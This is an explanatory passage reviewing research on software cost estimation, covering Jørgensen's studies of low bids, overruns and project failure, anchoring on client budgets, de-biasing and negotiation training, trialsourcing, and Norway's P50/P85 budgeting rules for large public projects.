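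A skilled firm may charge more because it understands the job better. Jørgensen invited 35 software companies to bid a fixed price for the same project. Companies with experience of similar projects bid about 60% more on average than those without it. The 17 companies that had taken part in a preliminary phase, where they could learn about the project, bid 70% more than the others. Some small, young companies may have bid low on purpose to gain experience or a reference, but experience still made a substantial difference after Jørgensen adjusted for company size.

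Inexperienced bidders may also not realise what they don't know. The Dunning–Kruger effect is the finding that people with little skill overrate themselves the most, though psychologists still disagree about its cause. For *Relations between effort estimates, skill indicators, and measured programming skill* (2019), Jørgensen, Bergersen and Liestøl tested 104 Java developers from one company in Poland and one in Ukraine. The developers estimated four larger programming jobs and five small tasks, then did the small tasks as a test of skill.

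The least skilled developers gave the lowest estimates for the larger jobs but the highest for the small tasks. Nobody did the larger jobs, so the study can't directly show how wrong those estimates were, but the least skilled developers were very unlikely to have been the fastest. A client would have had trouble identifying them, because experience, the employer's grading and the developers' own ratings were only moderately related to the test results.

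At vWorker, however, Jørgensen found no correlation between the size of a bid and the bidder's earlier ratings or failures. The ratings were crude, since clients gave 72% of projects the top score. Still, a low price isn't generally a sign of low skill. Bidders' ignorance of their own limits probably matters most on larger, more complex jobs.

### From a low price to a failed project

Jørgensen accepted four of the 35 bids, and each of the four companies built the system. He chose one mainly for price, two for price and competence together, and one mainly for competence. The three chosen at least partly for price had cost overruns of 130–174%, while the one chosen mainly for competence overran by 15%.

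Four companies are too few to show how large the effect usually is. The competent company charged more than seven times as much as the cheapest, so if bids roughly matched estimated costs, the client would have paid far less for the cheapest even after covering its whole overrun. But the cheapest company's software was of lower quality than the others', and with cheaper bids the client generally had to do more work to support and monitor the development.

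Under a fixed price, the supplier is supposed to pay for an overrun. But a specification rarely covers every aspect of a system's quality, so a supplier that is losing money can spend less on whatever the contract leaves open. Jørgensen tested whether projects with low bids failed more often, using vWorker's records of 785,326 projects and about 4.8 million bids from 2001 to 2012. After excluding projects under $100 and those with only one bidder, he had 111,487 projects. He counted a project as failed if the client rated it 3 or lower out of 10 or if it was cancelled after a dispute. By this definition, 28% failed.

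Among providers with similar records, choosing a bid 25% below the average was associated with 9% higher odds of failure. Jørgensen calls this a 9% increase in the likelihood of failure, but 9% higher odds would raise a 28% failure rate only to about 30%.

Clients who cared most about price also chose providers with slightly worse records. On average, 14% of these providers' earlier projects had failed, compared with 11% for providers chosen by the clients who cared least. Jørgensen found that 30% of projects failed when the provider's record was typical of the first group, and 22% when it was typical of the second. He concludes that choosing less skilled providers does more harm than choosing overoptimistic ones. These failure rates probably exaggerate the effect of skill, because they aren't adjusted for other differences between the projects. In his own statistical model, going from 11%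 to 14% earlier failures would raise a 22% failure rate only to about 24%, although the model's broad rating categories may miss some differences in skill.

Clients who chase low prices may also be worse clients. To check this, Jørgensen added each client's history of failures to the model, and the other results barely changed. In *Failure Factors of Software Projects at a Global Outsourcing Marketplace*, he analysed the same marketplace with a different model. Clients who accepted an average or higher price had 17% lower odds of failure than those who chose a bid at least 20% below the average. Most vWorker projects were tiny, with a mean price of $146, but the main results held for the largest 10%. These analyses concern failures, not overruns, so they support the winner's curse only indirectly.

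### Telling selection from influence

A supplier may overrun on most of the contracts it wins even if clients' budgets never affected its estimates. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013) argue that overruns don't prove deception either, because honest errors cancel out across all proposed projects but not across the ones a government chooses to build. They were arguing against Flyvbjerg, who had reasoned that honest errors would roughly cancel out.

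Eliasson and Fosgerau illustrated this with 461 proposed Swedish road and rail investments. They treated the listed costs and benefits as true, added unbiased random errors, and then selected the 100 projects that appeared to offer the most benefit for their cost. The selected projects overran their costs by about 15% on average when the errors had a standard deviation of 30%, and by about 30% when it was 50%. Selection could therefore produce overruns of the usual size, though the simulation can't show that it caused the overruns seen in practice. Selection could also affect companies that never ask for bids, because managers who choose between their own projects by estimated cost will favour the underestimated ones.

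The losing bids would help to separate the effect of selection from the influence of an announced budget. Choosing the lowest bid doesn't change the average of all the bids, whereas a budget that influences bidders lowers the losing bids too. Most of the bids that the Norwegian agency received after announcing its budget were similar and far below the actual cost. Choosing the lowest of several similar bids can't explain that gap, unless the losing bidders could have built the system for a third of the actual cost.

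Overruns caused by selection should grow with the number of bidders and with the gap between the winning bid and the average bid, while a low budget can affect an estimate even when only one firm bids. The most convincing test would be to show the budget to randomly chosen firms, record all the firms' private estimates before they bid, and have both winners and losers build the system. The experiment with 46 companies had no contract at stake, so selection can't explain its results.

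Eliasson and Fosgerau suggest a test that uses only completed projects. If selection explains the inflated forecasts, they should be most inflated for the projects that turned out worst, because a poor project is chosen only if an error makes its forecast look better. But promoters of poor projects also have the most reason to exaggerate, so this pattern wouldn't rule out deception.

Jørgensen reports in his slides that in-house software projects, where nobody chooses between suppliers, do not overrun on average. If so, supplier selection might account for much of the usual 30% overrun. But in-house teams may also find it easier to drop features when they run late, which would also keep their overruns down.

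### What clients can do

Jørgensen advises clients to choose two or three suppliers from a large group on competence alone, and to ask only those for a price. In the example, going from ten bidders to three would reduce the overrun from 46% to 25%. He also recommends comparing bids with an independent estimate and avoiding very low ones unless the bidder can explain them, for instance by having ready-made components. Choosing the bid closest to the average leads to much lower overruns, according to Jørgensen, but colluding bidders can push the average up, and a client using this method would have missed provider A.

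The order in which a client requests prices during a negotiation can also affect the bids. In another study, Jørgensen asked 30 outsourcing companies to bid on both a full and a reduced version of a specification. Those that started with the full version bid 27% less for the reduced version than those that started with the reduced one. He therefore suggests that clients ask at the outset for a separate price for each part of the system.

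All of this depends on the client recognising competent suppliers. Jørgensen recommends doing this through "trialsourcing", where several suppliers do a paid piece of work before the client chooses one. None of the 176 vWorker projects that used it failed, although about 25 would have failed at the marketplace's usual rate of 14%. The difference is too large to be luck, but clients who pay for a trial may also be more careful in other ways. In an analysis of projects over $1,000 with at least two bidders, projects were also less than half as likely to fail when the client rehired a previous supplier.

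Later results were less encouraging. In *A field experiment on trialsourcing and the effect of contract types*, Jørgensen and Grov (2021) invited 57 freelancers to do a two-hour trial task. Thirty-six did acceptably, and 16 of them went on to complete a project. The trial may have kept out the least skilled, but it largely failed to predict how well those hired would do. Two hours may be too short, since Jørgensen had earlier recommended trials of at least one or two weeks.

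Half of the 16 freelancers worked for a fixed price and half for hourly pay. Hourly pay seems to have led to lower costs, but the software was no better.

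## Attempts to protect estimates from budgets and pressure

Even if a client chooses bidders for their competence, announcing a budget can lower all the bidders' estimates. Asking for the ideal effort first seems to make estimates more realistic, but the experiments that tested this didn't give estimators a figure from a client. Other remedies deal more directly with misleading numbers or the people who insist on them.

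### A workshop on bias

In *An Experimental Evaluation of a De-biasing Intervention for Professional Software Developers*, Martin Shepperd, Carolyn Mair and Magne Jørgensen tested whether teaching developers about anchoring protects them from it. Their workshop lasted two to three hours and covered over-optimism, overconfidence, anchoring and other biases, with examples from psychology and a practical task. Immediately afterwards, 118 developers answered the interdependence study's questions about lines of code per hour, with either 1 or 200 as the misleading number. The researchers compared them with 292 developers who had answered in that earlier study without a workshop.

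The unit makes the results easy to misread. Effort is program size divided by productivity, so a high productivity figure implies little work. A program of 10,000 lines takes 50 hours at 200 lines an hour and 10,000 hours at one line an hour. The high number therefore corresponds to a low client budget.

| Number in the question | Workshop | Median estimate (lines per hour) | Implied effort for 10,000 lines (hours) |
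| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | No | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | Yes | 30 | 333 |
| 1 | No | 10 | 1,000 |
| 1 | Yes | 10 | 1,000 |

These medians exclude Nepal, Vietnam and the United Kingdom, where estimates were unusually high or low and either all or none of the developers had attended the workshop. They cover the remaining 272 developers, 102 of whom had attended it.

The workshop helped against the kind of number that leads to promises that are too low, but it didn't remove the effect. The trained developers' answers still implied three times as much work after one question as after the other, compared with ten times for untrained developers.

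The article's abstract reports an effect size of 1.19 for the anchors and a substantial reduction from the workshop, with 0.72 in brackets. (An effect size here is the difference between two groups' average estimates divided by the spread of the estimates.) The article's calculations show that the 1.19 covers all 410 developers, trained and untrained, while the 0.72 compares trained developers with untrained ones. The 0.72 is therefore the size of the workshop's own effect, not what remained of the anchors' effect after training.

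In the article's averages, which exclude the highest and lowest answers, the gap between the high and low groups was 73 lines per hour without the workshop and 21 with it, a reduction of about 70%. But the workshop also made the estimates much less varied. Dividing each gap by the matching spread gives an effect size of about 1.3 without the workshop and 1.2 with it, so the effect hardly changed by this measure. The gap in lines per hour seems the better guide, because a company cares how far its estimates move, not how that shift compares with the usual disagreement between estimates.

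Oddly, the workshop did not help people who saw the low number, 1 line per hour. Anyone who had learned to resist anchors in general should have given higher estimates, but the group's average fell slightly, from 13 lines to 10. The researchers point out that estimates near zero have little room to fall, but this doesn't explain why they didn't rise. They also suggest that the workshop mainly made people aware of numbers that encourage optimism, which seems likely because so much of it was about optimism and overconfidence. Developers who had become more modest about their own speed would be harder to mislead with a low budget, but not with a generous one.

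The researchers assigned the two numbers at random, but not who attended the workshop. Some of the difference could therefore come from the companies involved, although it would be strange for slower companies to give lower estimates only after the high number. A more serious concern is that the trained developers had just spent hours hearing about biases when they saw a question containing a suspicious number. The researchers also acknowledge that the benefit may not last. Other attempts have had mixed results. One study of oil and gas industry personnel found that teaching reduced overconfidence but not anchoring, whereas *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, which combines 2,601 measurements, suggests that anchoring is weaker or absent where researchers tried to counteract it.

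### Removing the number

In his Copenhagen talk ten years earlier, Jørgensen said that awareness of bias helps only indirectly, by persuading people to choose a way of estimating that is less prone to it. He thought the most reliable way was to keep misleading information from the estimator altogether.

He had tested weaker measures in an experiment with 171 Java developers, which compared leaving irrelevant text in a task description, highlighting it, blacking it out, and omitting it from the start. He concluded only that blacking out text, the "black-ink method", may help, and he called such techniques typically the second-best option. Somebody who blacks out a budget before estimating has already read it, and in the studies of first impressions, telling developers to forget a number seemed, if anything, to strengthen its effect.

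Jørgensen proposed that someone other than the estimators remove anything misleading, irrelevant or inessential from the specification. The estimators then use what is left to forecast the most likely effort. Under this proposal, anyone who knows what result the client or manager hopes for stays out of the estimation. Afterwards, the estimators read the less relevant material and may change their estimate only if they have very good arguments for doing so.

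His rule is that when an estimate exceeds the budget, the company removes functions or simplifies the solution and leaves the estimate alone. Any smaller version then goes through the same procedure. Suppose the estimators forecast 120 man-months and the client can pay for 90. The company proposes dropping the reporting module, and the estimators, who still don't know the budget, forecast 112 for the rest. The module evidently needed little work, like the feature in the Swedish interviews whose removal saved almost nothing, so the company has to cut something else too.

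The argument for the filter is that an estimator who has never seen a budget can't anchor on it. The control groups in the seminar and field experiments show roughly what such people estimate. Knowing what to filter is harder. At one of Jørgensen's seminars, software professionals estimated a programming task at 20 hours on average, but at 39 hours when the specification also described the users' desktop applications, the web design of other systems and some details about passwords. Irrelevant text can raise estimates as well as lower them, so a company that deleted such details but left the budget in could end up with lower estimates than before.

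If a low budget means that the client wants something simple, the person preparing the specification could leave out the budget figure and still give the estimators the useful information by writing that the client wants a basic version with standard reports.

The exclusion rule would be the hardest part to follow. At the Brazilian company, the team leaders who ran the estimation sessions also heard the customers' complaints about deadlines. Excluding them would have removed the pressure, but also much of the knowledge about what the customer had asked for. A firm with five developers might have nobody left to make the estimate. Jørgensen presented the procedure as a possible approach, and the experiments support its central idea better than they support the whole procedure.

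### Giving planners a better number

If people base their estimates on whatever number they see, a company could show them an accurate one. Lorko, Servátka and Zhang (2019), in *How to Improve the Accuracy of Project Schedules*, tested this with students in their Sydney laboratory. Participants had to find the two numbers that added up to exactly 100 in each of ten 16-number grids. The instructions didn't mention that the numbers had decimals, which made the task look much easier than it was. Before starting, participants estimated how long all ten grids would take, and they earned more for accurate estimates and for fast work with few mistakes.

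One group got only this description. Two other groups also learned that earlier participants had needed 18 minutes and 13 seconds (1,093 seconds) on average, one before estimating and the other after making a first estimate that it could then revise. Another group saw an example grid, including the decimals, but did not learn the average.

| What participants knew | People | Mean estimate (seconds) | Mean actual time (seconds) | Mean size of the error (seconds) |
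| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short description | 38 | 601 | 1,093 | 725 |
| Past average, before estimating | 29 | 798 | 914 | 275 |
| Past average, after a first estimate | 29 | 814 | 986 | 425 |
| Example grid | 34 | 1,149 | 1,144 | 1,012 |

Seeing the past average made people's estimates significantly more accurate, whether they saw it before or after their first estimate. The example grid eliminated the underestimation on average, but individual estimates ranged from a couple of minutes to almost two hours, and the typical error was no smaller than with the short description. The grid is therefore little help to a manager who receives one estimate from one person. This result also casts doubt on the common belief that a more detailed specification will fix poor estimates.

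In both groups that saw the past average, the median estimate was 900 seconds, so most people didn't simply copy the average. This was sensible, because a few slow participants had pulled the average up, and the median time in the original group was 919 seconds.

Those who had already made an estimate raised it from 456 seconds to 814. By the weighting formula used for the seminar experiments, they gave the past average a weight of 0.56. The seminar participants gave a customer's number a weight of 0.88, even though they had just read that the customer knew very little. The comparison is loose because these were different people doing very different tasks, but it gives no reason to think that people naturally trust a good number more than a bad one.

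Participants in all four groups, including those who had never heard about the decimals, typically said they were "confident" in their estimates. A manager who asked "Are you sure?" would probably have got the same answer from each group.

Lorko, Servatka and Zhang (2025) apply this to companies in *A Better Way to Avoid Project Delays*, an article for managers in the MIT Sloan Management Review. They warn that a chief executive's optimistic schedule is extremely likely to affect a team's estimates if the team finds it plausible, and they recommend working from past projects instead. A management summary from VSE, a university of economics in Prague, calls figures from past projects "helpful anchors".

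The advice is sensible, but the experiment didn't test it against a chief executive's target. Nobody who saw the past average had also seen a misleading target, so the result shows that past durations can make up for a poor description, not that they can counteract the effect of a low budget. The closest evidence is less encouraging. Løhre and Jørgensen gave software developers a new, more relevant number to counter a misleading one. According to *An Experimental Evaluation of a De-biasing Intervention for Professional Software Developers*, this had some effect but came far from eliminating the bias.

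The laboratory also had a record of many people doing exactly the same job, which few companies have. In a company, someone has to decide which old projects resemble the new one, and a manager who wants a low estimate can choose the quick ones. The records may be misleading if people rounded their hours to the approved budget or recorded work on one task under another. Even in the laboratory, the average of 1,093 seconds left out five people who had given up, much as a company's list of completed projects leaves out cancelled ones.

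Lorko and colleagues add a practical reason to show the record early, though the timing made no significant difference in their experiment. At work, a first estimate can already be a commitment to colleagues, and someone who increases it later may look incompetent.

### Learning to say no

In *Moving on from the software engineers' gambit*, Matsubara, Steinmacher and colleagues (2023) tested a short course for estimators whose managers have read a forecast and want a lower one. The course adapts well-known negotiation methods, in which people look for the interests behind a demand, propose alternatives that serve both sides, and rely on objective criteria instead of pressure. The researchers turned these methods into nine "defense lenses". An earlier group of practitioners had found some of the lenses hard to understand and wanted more examples, so the researchers made two interactive videos,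 which together take less than half an hour.

Each video describes situations where somebody presses for a lower estimate. The viewer chooses from four responses, gets a score, and then hears which responses give in and which defend the estimate. Some of the lenses would have suited the Brazilian tester who gave up a day of testing. With "Reality test", the tester would have asked the leader what would happen if the change broke the other system after a shorter test. With "Candidate commitments", the tester might have offered the main function in eight days and the full test results two days later.

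To evaluate the course, the researchers randomly assigned 22 practitioners to watch the videos and 23 to a control group, who answered questions about pressure they had faced at work and what resulted from it. Sixteen people in each group finished. Before and after the videos or questions, participants rated how strongly they intended to defend their estimates, how good an idea they thought that was, whether people important to them would approve, and whether they felt able to do it. At the end, they also chose responses to five scenarios involving pressure.

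Among those who watched the videos, the intention to defend estimates rose significantly (p = 0.008), as did the belief that others would approve (p = 0.027). Their confidence that they could do it didn't rise significantly, although the course was meant to teach that skill. But answers to the confidence questions weren't very consistent with one another, so the study may have measured confidence badly.

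The comparison with the control group is much weaker. After the training, the control group scored at least as high as the trained group on all four ratings. It may have been more willing to defend estimates from the start, which can easily happen with 16 people in each group. The trained group typically chose to defend the estimate in four out of five scenarios and the control group in three, a difference just short of significance (p = 0.052, one-tailed). The videos had also given the trained group practice in answering this sort of question.

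Matsubara and colleagues conclude that the course increases people's chances of defending their estimates. The results make this plausible but don't establish it, because nobody observed whether participants defended an estimate at work, or whether a manager or customer gave way when they did. The 13 people who dropped out were more experienced on average and said they had trouble finding time. The researchers aren't worried about this, because they expect inexperienced people to benefit most. But experienced people probably do much of the negotiating with customers.

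All 16 trained participants thought the ideas would be useful in their jobs. The only lens that none of them named as especially useful was "Choose your battles", which is about deciding when an estimate isn't worth defending.

A negotiation method protects whatever estimate a person brings to it. Someone who has unknowingly anchored on a customer's budget will defend the low estimate as sincerely as a realistic one, and a developer who has tripled an estimate out of habit might learn to defend the padding. The method helps people who knowingly give way to pressure, and it works best together with something that improves the estimate beforehand.

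### Two figures instead of one

Norway has changed the rules for setting budgets instead of training the people who make estimates. Its State Project Model applies to government investments expected to cost more than 1 billion kroner, or 300 million for digital projects. As NTNU's Concept programme's *The State Project Model for large investment projects* explains, outside advisers under contract to the Ministry of Finance review each project twice: once before the government chooses a concept, and again before Parliament decides on funding. (NTNU is the Norwegian University of Science and Technology.)

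An uncertainty analysis gives each project two cost figures, the P50 and the P85. The agency manages the project towards a target set at the P50. A circular from the Norwegian government (2025) sets the budget higher, normally at the P85 minus the value of the project's "cut list" of things it could do without. If the P50 is 1,000 million kroner, the P85 is 1,200 million and the cut list is worth 50 million, the target is 1,000 million and the budget is 1,150 million.

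Stating the probabilities makes it harder to mistake a 50% chance for a safe promise. The reserve is also visible to everyone, unlike the extra days that the Brazilian team leaders hid, but it isn't part of the agency's target.

Klakegg (2025), in *State of Norwegian Projects*, presents results for 94 projects measured against the target, along with the corresponding results for budgets:

| Figure | Share of projects that should stay below it | Share that did | Average difference between final cost and the figure |
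| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target (P50) | 50% | 41% | 4.4% above |
| Budget (about P85) | 85% | 74% | 4.8% below |

These are very good results for this subject. *Avoiding Cost Overrun Through Stochastic Cost Estimation and External Quality Assurance* (2022) similarly found that only about 25% of 96 projects exceeded their budgets.

Still, projects have exceeded their budgets more often than the P85 label implies. 74% stayed within budget instead of the expected 85%, and that gap is unlikely to be chance. 41% stayed within the P50 estimate instead of 50%, which could be chance with so few projects. The cut list may explain part of the budget overruns, because it puts the budget below the real P85 and a project that overspends may not have made the cuts.

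The averages also imply that budgets were about 10% higher than targets. That would be far too small a reserve for most software work; in the lognormal example, the P85 was 51% above the median.

Agencies don't seem to spend the reserve just because it exists. The average project finished almost 5% below the whole budget, whereas final costs should cluster around that budget if agencies treated all of it as theirs. This is some evidence that people don't always use up a generous allowance, at least when their own target is lower.

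*Evaluation of Probabilistic Project Cost Estimates* (2021) reports more favourable results for 69 large Norwegian government projects. The P50 estimates were quite accurate and unbiased, and the ranges around them were reasonably realistic. But the width of a project's range didn't help identify which projects had more uncertain costs. So the method seems to give a ministry about the right reserve for a whole portfolio, but not a way to predict which projects will need it.

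It is harder to say how much of the good record comes from the two figures. Projects in the scheme also get an outside review, which may matter more. In *The impact of external quality assurance of costs estimates on cost overruns*, Odeck concludes from Norwegian road projects that quality assurance reduces overruns. Smaller road projects, which the scheme didn't cover, had very large overruns, but small projects differ from large ones in other ways. According to Klakegg, the road authority had also begun using probabilistic estimates in the mid-1990s, before the reviews started in 2000. Much of the research comes from the Concept programme, which is funded by the Ministry of Finance but doesn't review the projects itself.

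### Growth before the budget exists

A project can stay within its budget because its estimated cost rose before anyone set the budget. Several studies found that estimates for Norwegian projects regularly grew by tens of per cent between early planning and the final decision to invest, even when the project's concept had passed the first review. By then, the government had chosen the project over others based on the lower estimate.

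In 2017, the Ministry of Finance therefore introduced an earlier cost target, which applies while the agency works out the details, and required the agency to log every change in content or cost. In the June 2025 study *Kostnadskontroll i prosjekters tidligfase*, Welde, Aass and Haaskjold examined 20 road, rail, building and IT projects under these rules and interviewed 12 people. At the end of the planning phase, the estimates were on average only 3% above the early target, with little difference between sectors. The researchers think the deviations would probably have been considerably larger without the target.

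About 75% of the changes in the logs raised the cost and 18% lowered it. Most of the increases came from "maturation", meaning that the agency understood the project better as it planned in more detail. New requirements from outside accounted for very little. Reductions came mainly from decisions to change the solution or cut its scope. Jørgensen wanted companies to respond in the same way to an estimate above the budget.

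However, these results would look the same if planners had simply adjusted some estimates towards the target. A planner who knows the target is 1,000 million kroner could anchor on it, or lower a few uncertain items until the total fits. A complete log would help to distinguish this from real savings, because it would describe what the project gave up for each reduction. But the logs varied a lot in quality, and often didn't record who had made a decision, when, or what it cost.

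The agencies also set the early target some time after the government has chosen a concept, so any growth in the estimate between the two doesn't count as a deviation. Welde and colleagues call for further research on this growth, and they advise agencies to admit more uncertainty in their earliest estimates.

Interviewees were mostly positive and thought the rules had made agencies more disciplined, although some complained of slower decisions. Some also worried that focusing on investment cost could harm users and raise later running costs. The study didn't measure benefits, so it can't show whether the cuts removed luxuries or things that people needed. The final costs of these 20 projects will be a better test of the estimates. If the savings were real, the projects should overrun their P50 targets no more often than earlier ones did.
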